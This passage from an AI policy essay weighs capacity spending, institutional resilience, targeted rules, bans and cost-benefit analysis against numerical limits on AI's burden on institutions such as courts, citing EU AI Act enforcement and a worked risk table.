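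Such limits work best where someone already controls access, as when a health regulator approves new systems. Adoption is slow in some of these fields anyway, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that safety concerns already slow the spread of AI where mistakes are dangerous. Nobody controls access to chatbots in this way, because anyone with a phone can start using one. For example, although a court can limit the length of filings, it can't control how quickly the public learns to write them with AI.

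**Spending on capacity**, such as hiring more judges to clear a backlog, is usually the best first response for courts and agencies. It helps whether the extra work comes from AI or a recession, and it doesn't stop people from using services they are entitled to. Its main disadvantages are cost and delay. It also can't repair some kinds of damage, such as lost trust in the news.

Regulators also need the capacity to evaluate models. The EU unit that does this has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If a thorough evaluation took six people three months, the unit could complete 24 a year. Large fines would do little to deter companies if the unit never had time to examine their models.

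### Resilience and institutional reform

Some researchers would respond to AI mainly by strengthening institutions, with much less emphasis on limits. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announce STABL, a research organisation with this aim. They expect AI to improve quickly and transform society, but at a pace set by people and organisations, which will change more slowly than the technology. They consider resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence.

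Capable models will probably remain widely available, so a society has to be able to cope with them even if some developers slow down. Resilience also protects against harm that nobody predicted. For example, a court with experienced staff and spare capacity can handle a surge in filings even if no one foresaw the cause.

Kapoor and colleagues also object that limits on adoption can protect institutions that need to change. They cite resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers, and bans on legal advice from AI. A ban on AI legal advice might keep a court's workload within its boundary, and the boundary would then appear to be a success even though people with good claims went without help.

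Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example of what to do instead. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. They would ask whether computer simulations could replace some tests and whether regulators could work differently, while a defender of existing institutions might take the delay as proof that AI will change little. In courts, the same approach would mean simplifying procedures as well as adding judges.

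The weakness of this position is that reform can be slower than the harm. In American federal courts, self-represented cases have grown much faster than the number of judges. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), which also favours a resilience agenda, warns that AI adoption in American critical infrastructure is growing faster than the ability to protect against its risks.

Governments can use a boundary to check whether resilience is growing fast enough. A ministry can promise a more resilient court for years while the backlog grows, but a numerical boundary would require it to show that capacity was keeping ahead of demand. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, so a temporary limit would fit their approach if it expired once the institution had caught up. Their objection applies mainly to limits that preserve the present arrangement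 for its own sake.

### Rules for specific harms

A government can also regulate harmful uses directly. Since August, EU law has required companies to tell users when they are talking to an AI and to label deepfakes. Lawmakers can write such rules without knowing how many deepfakes a society can tolerate. The rules also make a particular company responsible, and a court can decide whether it broke the law. For most harms with a clear cause and an identifiable victim, direct regulation is more useful than a boundary.

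According to Xinhua, the EU has postponed its AI rules for certain high-risk systems until December 2027, and those for high-risk systems built into regulated products until August 2028. Enforcement also depends on the member states. Yicai's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), a Chinese business report, notes that only eight had named a national contact point by March 2026, although the deadline was August 2025.

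But rules for individual uses can fail even when everyone obeys them. For example, every car in a city can meet its emissions standard while the air gets worse because there are more cars. Many governments therefore limit pollution in the air as well as the exhaust from each car. If pollution exceeds the limit, they can tighten the emissions standard or restrict traffic.

AI-assisted complaints can have a similar effect by overwhelming an agency, even if each one is honest, lawful and useful to the person who sends it. The agency would not detect this by applying rules to individual complaints. With a boundary on the total, it could see when to simplify its forms or hire staff, which is the best argument for having a boundary alongside ordinary rules.

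### Outright prohibitions

Bans suit practices that are unacceptable in any amount. The AI Act bans systems that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities, and certain forms of social scoring, in which an authority or company rates people on their behaviour or character. Yicai reports that a further ban took effect on 2 December 2026, covering systems that generate child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

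A ban is easier to explain than a numerical limit, and nobody has to divide an allowance among companies. It also doesn't require proof that society is close to a breaking point. A person whose face appears in a fake sexual image has suffered harm even if it is the only such image in the country.

When a practice is banned outright, a boundary adds nothing and could do harm by suggesting that some amount of the practice is acceptable. Counting violations still helps governments decide how many investigators to hire. Bans need precise definitions, since a rule against manipulation should not catch ordinary advertising. They are also poorly suited to tools with many good uses. A country that banned AI-written legal complaints would stop pointless complaints, but also those that help tenants keep their homes.

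### Cost-benefit analysis

Cost-benefit analysis compares what each policy would achieve with what it would cost. It can compare a limit on AI directly with alternatives such as hiring more judges. It also counts the benefits of AI, which a limit on harm can easily leave out. If a slightly higher level of AI use would save many lives and add little risk, the analysis would show that a strict limit is a mistake.

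Cost-benefit analysis is much less helpful when the result depends mostly on a rare disaster. For example, a fast rollout of AI might bring $100 million a year in benefits and a slow one $70 million. A breakdown would cost $1 billion, but would be only a fifth as likely under the slow rollout.

| Yearly chance of breakdown with a fast rollout | Net benefit of fast rollout | Net benefit of slow rollout |
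|---|---|---|
| 1% | $90 million | $68 million |
| 3.75% | $62.5 million | $62.5 million |
| 10% | $0 | $50 million |

The right choice depends on whether the chance is above or below 3.75%. If experts can say only that it is between 1% and 10%, the calculation can't show which choice is right. A boundary could provide a cautious default until better evidence arrives, though it would not supply the missing probability. It could also show the combined effect of many decisions. If governments analyse each AI system separately, they might approve a hundred of them because each one's effect on the risk is tiny.

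Governments can combine the two methods through a principle from industrial safety, "as low as reasonably practicable", which sets two limits. A risk above the upper limit is unacceptable, and a risk below the lower limit needs no further action. Between the limits, whoever creates the risk has to reduce it unless the cost would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit. The experts in Schuett's survey supported this approach for AI (0.90).

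For the court with a capacity of 100 cases a week, the lower limit might be 80 and the upper limit 95. Below 80, the government would change nothing. Between 80 and 95, it would compare the costs and benefits of more staff, simpler forms and shorter filings. Above 95, it would have to reduce the load or add capacity, even if this meant taking money from something else.
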